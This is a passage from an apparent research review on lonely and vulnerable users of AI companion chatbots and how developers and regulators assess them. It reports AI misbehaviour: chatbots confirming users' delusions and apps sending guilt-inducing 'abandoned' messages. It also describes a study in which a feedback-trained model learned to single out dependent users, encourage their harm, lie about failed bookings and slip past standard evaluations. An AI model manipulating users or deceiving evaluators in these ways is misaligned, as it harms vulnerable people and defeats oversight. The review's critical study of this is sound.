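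Leaving out the 31 who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure, 66.8 per cent of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8 per cent the transparent one, and 19.4 per cent liked both equally. A smaller share of parents (53.4 per cent) preferred the relational one. Adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30 out of 5), emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83) and somewhat more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64), but not significantly more helpful.

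The table compares adolescents who preferred each style. For the first three measures, 50 is the average in a reference population and 10 is the standard deviation. The isolation scale runs from 8 to 40 and, despite its name, closely resembles the UCLA Loneliness Scale.

| Measure | Who answered | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | Parent | 46.6 | 51.9 | 0.55 |
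| Stress | Adolescent | 55.8 | 51.6 | 0.46 |
| Anxiety | Adolescent | 51.3 | 44.9 | 0.59 |
| Isolation | Adolescent | 16.8 | 14.0 | 0.37 |

The gaps in family relationships, stress and anxiety were significant, but the gap in isolation was not. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both, but did not differ significantly on this measure from those who preferred the transparent one. Depression did not differ significantly, but parents rated it and may not have known how their children felt.

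Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, far too few to distinguish a gap of 0.37 from one of 0.59, so the results do not establish that anxiety matters and loneliness doesn't. Kim and colleagues also tested each trait separately, so it is unclear whether anxiety would still matter among equally lonely adolescents.

The adolescents who preferred relational AI were about as anxious as the average young person, although the study's full title describes them as "socially and emotionally vulnerable". Those who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusual in being half a standard deviation less anxious than average. Perhaps most adolescents like a warm chatbot, and a few untroubled ones don't need the warmth.

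The evidence on age itself is thin. Younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.15 between age and trust), but they also rated the transparent one as more likeable and helpful, so they may have given higher ratings in general. All of these results concern which chatbot adolescents liked after reading somebody else's conversation. The study did not test whether they would use that chatbot more, depend on it or take its advice.

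### Dependent users who are not lonely

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, nearly all of them American. Loneliness correlated 0.53 with neuroticism but only 0.10 with session length. Lonelier users reported more problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control or causes trouble, even after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, agreeableness and social network size (a standardised coefficient of 0.17). Neither neuroticism nor a lack of human contacts fully explains that link. Depression might explain it, but the survey did not measure depression.

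The researchers then used a clustering method to sort the users into seven groups by the similarity of their answers. The table gives each group's averages in standard deviations above or below the average for all users.

| Group | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled dependent | 18.3% | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely moderate | 13.6% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Socially challenged frequent | 10.9% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
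| Lonely light | 14.6% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23.0% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Disengaged light | 7.7% | −0.01 | −0.56 |
| AI-wary light | 11.9% | −0.54 | −1.00 |

Problematic chatbot use was high among both lonely and less lonely users. The lonely moderate users socialised little, which roughly fits the common picture of a dependent user as somebody with no one else to talk to. The fulfilled dependent users were a larger group with at least as much problematic use, but they were less lonely than average. They had adequate social lives and reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people.

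Belonging to a lonely group is a weak predictor of dependence. Of the users in the three lonely groups, 35 per cent were in a group with high problematic use, compared with 30 per cent of all other users.

The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The silhouette score, a common check, compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1 and averaged −0.04 here, so a typical user fitted a neighbouring group about as well as their own. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, and they chose seven partly because the result was easy to interpret. It is safer to conclude that loneliness and dependence often occur separately than that there are seven types of user.

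Some fulfilled dependent users may have been lonely when they started using a chatbot, then become attached to it as it relieved their loneliness. A survey that measured loneliness only after months of use would wrongly count them as dependent users who were never lonely.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalysed answers from 467 American and British adults who used AI socially, three quarters of whom named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT as their companion. They grouped people by how useful, enriching and responsive they found the AI, how close they felt to it, and how far they believed it could feel. They left loneliness out of the grouping so they could test more fairly whether it differed between groups. All the averages in the table are on seven-point scales.

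| Profile | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | Belief that it can feel | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 1.69 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 3.36 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 3.94 | 2.63 |

Sahandi and Banks found that the people closest to their AI were the least lonely, and those who treated it as a tool were the loneliest. But the most bonded group contained only about 30 people, and the user profiles together explained just 4 per cent of the variation in loneliness. Closeness to an AI may have relieved some people's loneliness, or people who bond easily may do so with both humans and chatbots. The study did not measure whether people who felt close to their AI found it hard to stop using it or were easier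 to persuade.

Even the most bonded users averaged just below the midpoint on whether the AI could feel. Some individuals surely scored higher, but people do not seem to need a firm belief that a chatbot can feel to become very close to it. This weakens the assumption that lonely people must see a mind in a chatbot before they become attached to it.

Surveys can also miss traits that researchers did not think to measure. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports interviews with 13 people in relationships with AI. Eight volunteered that they had ADHD or autism, and about half described past trauma. Only two mentioned reduced loneliness as a benefit. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common these traits are, but the results are a reason to ask about ADHD, autism and trauma in larger surveys.

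### Users in crisis

The most serious reported harms involve people who become delusional or suicidal while using a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show how many of these people were lonely.

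*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people harmed and from their families, partners and friends. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 55.1 per cent of the reports. Among those cases, the most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Companionship was the most frequent reason for using a chatbot, but it applied to only 20 per cent of cases. Of the reports, 32.4 per cent mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis.

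The study did not measure loneliness. Social isolation appeared in 56.8 per cent of the reports as a consequence of the episode. The questionnaire for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships. Of the few people whose relationship status was known, 31 were married and eight were single. But partners submitted 27 of the reports, so people who lived alone may have had nobody to report their case.

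Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had been through such spirals. They did not measure loneliness, but they found that conversations tended to continue much longer after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. All 19 users had shown delusional thinking, so the study cannot show how often such messages occur among people who come to no harm.

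Other work assumes that isolation is a risk. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and commentaries, includes socially isolated patients in a list of vulnerable people, but the list comes from an expert letter and isn't based on measurement. The vulnerabilities recorded in the case summaries in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) include bipolar disorder and earlier drug-induced psychosis. One entry lists social isolation, but alongside schizophrenia and a history of bullying, so it would be hard to argue from that case that isolation was the cause.

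*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) compared 241 AI users at elevated risk of psychosis with 605 at low risk. All were Americans aged 18 to 25, grouped by their answers to a screening questionnaire. In the elevated-risk group, 17.0 per cent agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3.1 per cent of the low-risk group. Buck and Maheux did not measure loneliness, but they suggest it as a possible reason for compulsive use.

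Youth and proneness to delusion are hard to separate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that early symptoms of schizophrenia and related disorders tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most. A high rate of delusions among young users could therefore reflect their age, how much they use AI, or an illness that was already developing.

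### Identifying people at risk

Loneliness was linked to dependence in the survey of 666 users, but the correlation was only 0.19, which makes loneliness a poor way to identify the most dependent users. If both are roughly normally distributed, the loneliest sixth of users would include about 26 per cent of the most dependent tenth, compared with 17 per cent by chance. A company that offered extra protection only to the loneliest sixth would miss about three quarters of the most dependent tenth, and roughly five out of six of the users it protected would not be in that tenth.

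Heavy use is much easier to observe, because a company can see it in its own records. Buck and Maheux relied on self-reported use, but their figures give an idea of how well such records might identify people prone to psychosis.

| Sign | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Sessions usually last over 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% |
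| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |

Screening for people who use AI several times a day would identify fewer than a quarter of the elevated-risk group. Screening for people who see AI as a therapist would identify almost half of the group, but it would also flag more than a fifth of everyone else. A company would also have to ask users whether they see AI this way or infer it from what they write.

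The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of false alarms. Suppose the 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users with possible psychosis or mania were as likely to use it several times a day as the elevated-risk group, and everyone else was as likely to do so as the low-risk group. Only about one in 640 of these frequent users would show such signs. Frequent use might justify a gentle reminder to take a break, but not treating somebody as ill.

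The content of messages can reveal more than their frequency. Moore and colleagues had a language model label messages for signs such as delusional thinking and suicidal thoughts. The model's agreement with human readers was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the human readers' agreement with one another (0.61). Such labels can detect a crisis in progress but are less useful for predicting one, because the user must already have written something alarming.

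Age, which also affects a user's legal protection, can be inferred from text with some success. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used a language model to find Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written, from clues such as stated ages and mentions of school. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95.4 per cent of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed 26 per cent of the teenage posts. These were public posts about AI relationships, which give more clues to age than a teenager's request to a chatbot for a recipe.

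A company can detect depression, loneliness or a lack of friends only when users write about them, as some Cleverbot users did about loneliness. Neuroticism and attachment anxiety are even harder to recognise without a questionnaire, because they are lasting tendencies and one anxious message may only reflect a bad day. In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, earlier use of companion apps predicted dependence and loneliness did not, but a company can't see whether its new users have already used a competitor's app.

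## What developers and regulators now assess

None of the main schemes for assessing chatbots reports results separately for lonely users. AI developers mostly publish figures for all users together. Laws single out children and people in crisis, and China's rules also cover older people and users who show signs of dependence.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as misuse, in which someone uses a model to influence other people. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, defines "critical capability levels", or abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. This definition, which refers to contexts,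 doesn't mention kinds of people. The company calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it.

Before first releasing a frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to each level. If the results pass an alert threshold, staff examine the risk more closely and plan a response. Before public release, a model that has reached the manipulation level needs a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

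The framework also has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. So far this tier covers weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. A chatbot that badly misled a few thousand lonely people might not cause harm on a severe scale, so it could fall outside the framework.

The company recommends relatively light security for models at the manipulation level, partly because it expects that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. That may be true of a propaganda campaign, which journalists can expose. But someone who talks mostly to a chatbot is less likely to have a friend point out that a claim sounds wrong.

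Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas where severe risk is most likely. The company's manipulation tests come from a study by Akbulut and colleagues, which compared topics and countries. After the study's conversations, the researchers also asked participants about their AI literacy and general trust in AI, so they could compare some kinds of user without running a new study. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the study's evaluations as the foundation for the company's testing of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

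King writes that the company is exploring how to test manipulation in higher-stakes discussions, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be more susceptible. Such a test would vary the situation rather than the person, but ethics limit both approaches. Akbulut and colleagues measured only minor harms because they considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, and that objection would be stronger if researchers deliberately recruited vulnerable people.

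### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this is about 1.2 million people. In the same research, the figure for messages was 0.03 per cent, according to the news site DIGIT.

Together, the two figures suggest that these people show signs of attachment in only a small share of their messages. If they send as many messages as other users, the share is about one in five (0.03 ÷ 0.15). If they send five times as many, it is about one in 25. A safeguard that checked their messages one at a time would therefore detect no sign of attachment in most of them.

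OpenAI's estimate concerns emotional dependence, not persuasion, and it can count only people whose messages reveal their attachment. It is also a single percentage for all users, so it does not show whether lonely people are more likely to be attached.

Gizmodo added the attached users to OpenAI's estimates for psychosis or mania and for suicide or self-harm, and got nearly three million people. That total assumes nobody belongs to more than one group, which is unlikely. It would help to know how many of the attached users are also in crisis.

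OpenAI also assesses how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It consulted 170 mental health experts and claimed to have reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 per cent, according to Gizmodo. When experts compared the new model's answers with the old one's, they found smaller reductions of 39 per cent for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies and 52 per cent for conversations about suicide, DIGIT reports. These figures describe the quality of ChatGPT's answers, not whether users became less dependent on it or less likely to follow bad advice.

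OpenAI applies different safeguards to some users. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that the company may move users it thinks are under 18 to a version that limits romantic roleplay and other sensitive content. If a teenager is in acute distress, the company may notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

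Anthropic has published the closest thing to a breakdown by vulnerability. In an earlier study, from 2025, it found that 2.9 per cent of conversations with its chatbot Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent. These figures do not measure Claude's influence on users.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring influence. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from their own values, or leads them to act against those values. For example, a user might send their partner an angry message that Claude wrote and later feel that the words weren't really their own.

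The researchers could not see what happened to users afterwards, so they measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that might have these effects. A version of Claude filtered out purely technical conversations and rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe ratings:

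| What the model rated | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Amplifying factor: reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Amplifying factor: treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

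Disempowerment potential tended to be greater when any of the four factors was more severe. The comparison is between types of user, or at least between the states users seemed to be in. The last factor is close to deference, since it includes people who asked Claude for permission or wrote that it knew better than they did. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it distorts a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

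Loneliness has no rating of its own. The vulnerability scale runs from a stable user with good support to someone in acute crisis. Having nobody to turn to could raise a person's score, but so could a divorce or a medical emergency, and a high score does not show which was the cause.

The link between vulnerability and disempowerment potential may also be partly an artefact, because the same model rated both from the same text. If a frightened user writes that the neighbours are plotting against her and Claude agrees, her message is evidence of her vulnerability and also part of the evidence that Claude confirmed a delusion. Measuring vulnerability with a questionnaire before the conversation would avoid this problem.

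The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severely vulnerable users have three times as many conversations as others, one in 300 conversations corresponds to about one in 900 users. The researchers also could not follow a person from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether anyone was becoming more dependent. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mainly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying the problem at the user level.

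About 9.5 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about science and technology. A lonely user might also look for company in these personal conversations. In most of the worrying cases, users asked Claude to decide for them or write their messages, and Claude did so.

Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or value judgements, but users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied. A developer that relied on customer satisfaction would therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

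### Loneliness under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The Act does not treat loneliness as a protected vulnerability. The ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

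The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices exclude loneliness from the specific social situations covered by the Act, because anyone can experience it and it isn't specific to a social or economic position. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples, which also suggests a narrower meaning than the ordinary one, which might include having no friends. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

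According to the guidelines, exploiting loneliness may still be illegal under another part of Article 5, which bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. If the widower's companion app invented a collapse in house prices so that he would sell in a panic, the ban on deception could apply regardless of how lonely he was. A case would be harder to make if the app only recommended selling and he agreed because he had come to depend on it. He might have a claim if the app exploited a weakness that came from his age, but a man of 40 in the same position would not.

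Article 5 also depends on harm to a person, whereas Google DeepMind's tests count attempts at manipulation even when they fail. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers need to measure attempts because they can observe a model's behaviour before release but may see harm only afterwards. An app's failed attempt to make a lonely user feel guilty would count in such a test but would probably not break Article 5.

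Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commit to assessing four risks in their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Lonely people are numerous enough to be a large population, but the definition seems aimed more at election interference than at a companion app that isolates its users one at a time. The Code has no provision for separate results for lonely people.

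### State laws in the United States

American companion chatbot laws focus on preventing suicide, protecting children and making sure people know they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. According to Just Security, when operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and have safeguards against sexually explicit material.

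From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. The reports will not show whether lonely people or any other group needed those referrals most.

New York's law, S3008C, took effect in November 2025. It requires chatbot operators to look for signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services, and remind them at least every three hours in a long conversation that they are talking to a computer. Its rules are much the same for adults and minors.

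Either law offers an adult who depends on a companion app but is not suicidal little beyond a reminder that the app is not human, and that reminder may not help much. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students who believed their partner was an AI still grew closer to it.

Laws in Oregon and Washington, due to take effect in January 2027, go further for minors. According to Just Security, they restrict manipulative tactics such as messages in which the chatbot acts abandoned. The restrictions do not cover adults, though an adult with nobody else to talk to might also find such messages hard to ignore.

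In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, particularly for children and teenagers. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to any rule or enforcement action.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China directly regulates emotional dependence, for both adults and children. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they offer this kind of interaction.

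China's interim regulations, translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, prohibit providers from catering to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships. Providers also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The rules address dependence and influence separately, so a provider could break the second rule without making anyone dependent.

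Other duties depend on who the user is or what condition they seem to be in:

| User | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Make clear that the service is an AI, give a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave without trying to keep them talking |
| Users who show signs of dependence | Display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that an AI generates the content |
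| People in crisis | Offer comfort and encourage them to seek help; if they threaten suicide or face a major financial loss, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Offer no virtual partners or relatives, and provide a minor mode with time limits and parental controls; obtain a guardian's consent for other companion services if the child is under 14 |
| Older people | Give guidance on healthy use, display clear safety warnings and respond promptly to requests for help |

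The duty to warn dependent users is hard to apply because the measures do not define how much dependence is too much, and Liu and colleagues' questionnaire has no threshold for it. A provider could set its own threshold so high that it would rarely have to show a warning.

Providers must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, change it substantially, or pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users on it. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service, how the provider handles crises, and how it protects minors and older people. The assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, as Just Security points out. Providers must warn dependent users, but the listed items do not require providers to report how many dependent users there are or whether they are lonely.

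The focus on age reflects a view that children and older people are especially prone to attachment. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes the psychologist Wang Zhechen, who attributes this to AI being always available, patient and compliant. It also cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. The figure is worrying, but a survey of minors cannot show that they are more prone to attachment than adults. The qualities Wang describes could appeal just as much to a lonely 35-year-old.

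The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) also criticise the measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups. Their article on more targeted regulation, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, proposes considering people's mental condition as well. That might bring in lonely users who are depressed, but it could still leave out those who have no mental illness, depending on how regulators defined "mental condition".

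*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares a draft of the measures with the California and New York laws. Xin argues that the American laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable. The final measures are less protective of older people than the draft, which would have banned services that imitate their relatives.

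The apps Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao closed their customised AI characters around the deadline, and some users lost characters modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed its users to its companion app Maoxiang. In Liu and colleagues' survey, Maoxiang was the only named app where the link between satisfying conversations and dependence was significantly stronger among lonelier users. ByteDance may therefore have sent some users from a general assistant to an app more likely to make them dependent, although the survey cannot establish that Maoxiang has this effect.

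Enforcement may also be weak. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy still said the app "may" require age verification, and noted that children can register with an adult's identity or phone number. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest fine under the measures at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. Authorities can also suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more.

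### Groups that each scheme distinguishes

A lonely 40-year-old who is not in crisis falls outside most of these categories. China's measures would give him extra protection once the provider noticed signs of dependence, and Anthropic's ratings would cover him only if his messages showed vulnerability, attachment or deference.

| Scheme | Groups it distinguishes | Results it reports or requires by group |
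|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | People in different countries | Persuasion results by country and topic |
| OpenAI | Minors and people in crisis | Rates of crisis and attachment, each for all users together |
| Anthropic | People who seem vulnerable, attached, dependent or deferential | Disempowerment potential by severity of each factor |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | People vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic situation | None |
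| EU Code of Practice | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | No breakdown by loneliness |
| California | Minors and people at risk of suicide | Number of crisis referrals, from 2027 |
| New York | People at risk of suicide | None |
| China | Minors, older people, people in crisis and dependent users | Age structure of users and protections for minors and older people |

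## Whether risk assessments should separate users by vulnerability

A stratified assessment of a chatbot reports results separately for groups of users as well as on average. None of the main company tests or laws calls for one that covers lonely people. The argument that developers should carry one out has five premises:

1. A chatbot affects some groups of users more than others.
2. An average over all users can hide the difference.
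3. Developers can identify and test the groups before release.
4. Knowing the difference would change a decision about the chatbot.
5. The benefit of knowing it outweighs the cost of finding out.

The argument is about what developers measure and report. Having a chatbot identify lonely users and treat them differently is a separate proposal with bigger problems.

### Whether effects differ between groups

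The evidence that loneliness changes a chatbot's effects is weak. Nobody has properly measured whether lonely people's beliefs shift more in a conversation than other people's, and in Liu and colleagues' survey, the interaction with loneliness explained only about 0.7 per cent of the variation in dependence. Supporters of stratified assessment can rightly reply that the evidence is weak partly because so few researchers have looked, but a lack of research does not justify separate results without some reason to expect a difference. There are modest reasons to expect one for loneliness, since lonely people seem somewhat more likely to turn to chatbots for company and may have fewer people to check a chatbot's claims with.

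Even if two groups are equally likely to follow a piece of advice, it may do one of them much more harm, and persuasion trials do not measure this difference. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to common questions about health and money. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with particular profiles. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles, and those of the most vulnerable users combined several problems, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

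Telling the models more about the user helped only a little. When the question included up to five facts about a highly vulnerable user, the score rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The researchers did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, and the judge may have marked answers down because a profile described somebody in trouble. Isolation was only one factor in vulnerability, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the drop.

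A chatbot may also behave differently towards different users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and try to draw unsafe replies from nine chatbots in 810 conversations. Among these users, the chatbots behaved worst with those who showed signs of psychosis or mania, better with those who had depression or insecure attachment, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their behaviour was significantly less concerning with simulated users who had no vulnerability.

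How much results differed between users depended on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely with almost every simulated user, so reporting its results separately for each kind of user would add little to its average. The behavior of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied more between kinds of user. None of the simulated users was simply lonely, although those with insecure attachment feared abandonment, as people with attachment anxiety do.

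There is good reason to think that some groups differ in how susceptible they are to influence by chatbots, including the people from different countries in Google DeepMind's manipulation study. It is still unclear whether lonely people are one of those groups.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a chatbot shifts the beliefs of 90 per cent of users by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those of the other 10 per cent by 8 points. The average shift is:

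0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points

The chatbot passes comfortably if the developer's limit is an average shift of 5 points, but it would fail if the developer applied that limit to each group, because the smaller group shifts by 8.

A lower limit on the average would not solve the problem. A limit of 2.5 would stop this chatbot, but it would also stop one that shifts every user by 2.6 points and has no large effect on anyone. An average of 2.6 could even come from a 26-point shift in a tenth of users and none in the rest.

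But an average misleads in this way only if it falls on one side of the limit and a group falls on the other. If the loneliest sixth of users shifted by 3 points and everyone else by 2, the average would be about 2.2, and both groups would be below a limit of 5, as the average is. The evidence on loneliness makes a small difference like this more plausible than a fourfold one.

### A model that singled out susceptible users

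A much larger difference could arise if a chatbot learned to treat susceptible users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in a simulation how this might happen. Companies can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers imitated this process with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, Llama replied to simulated users, and a language model rated the replies as those users might. The researchers then trained Llama to produce more of the replies that had earned a thumbs-up, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

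In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. Most of the users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of the behaviour. The researchers called these few "gameable" and gave them backgrounds implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the gameable users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

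The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests did not detect the change in its behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In another setting, where the model booked travel, it stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking at all.

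This early result shows only what could happen, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. Gullibility and dependence are also different from loneliness. Later work supports parts of the account. In Anthropic's study of real conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than usual, so ratings from real people can reward the wrong behaviour. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines a related danger, that ordinary users could deliberately rate replies to change what a model tells everyone. Neither study shows that a released chatbot has learned to single out dependent users.

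A stratified assessment would catch such a model only if the test users showed the signs it had learned to recognise. This is a reason to test with real people, who might show those signs even if the testers don't know what they are.

### False alarms in small groups

Developers can measure loneliness by adding the three-question scale to trials they already run. They could also divide users by age, income, personality and dozens of other traits, but the more small groups they test, the more likely they are to find one that appears vulnerable only by chance.

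Suppose a chatbot shifts everyone by exactly 2.6 points. A developer tests it on 2,000 people, half of whom talk to it, and splits them into ten groups of 200. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated shift in each group has a standard error of 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8 points. Any one group then has about a 20 per cent chance of exceeding the limit of 5 by luck. The chance that at least one group does so is:

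1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The developer would probably conclude that some group was at risk, even though all ten respond identically.

Requiring a statistically significant difference between a group and everyone else reduces false alarms, but ten tests at the usual 5 per cent level still have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The developer could lower this chance to about 5 per cent by testing each group at the 0.5 per cent level, but would then miss more real differences. If one group really shifted by 8 points and the others by 2, this trial would detect the difference about half the time at the usual level and about a fifth of the time at the stricter one.

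Velez and colleagues' trial of hidden persuasion shows how uncertain comparisons between groups of users can be. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations, and the others by 0.021, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.38). The published figures imply a confidence interval for the difference from about −0.05 to 0.13, so trusting users may have shifted less than the others or a good deal more.

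A developer can reduce false alarms by using earlier evidence to choose two or three groups in advance, and by repeating any surprising result with new participants. In the manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues corrected their comparisons between countries for the number of tests.

Loneliness can also pass, but an assessment can still separate participants by it, because researchers only need to know how lonely people are when they talk to the chatbot. They can ask on the day, or every week in a month-long trial. A permanent label on a user's account would be much harder to defend, since it could soon be out of date.

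### Testing persuasion on lonely people

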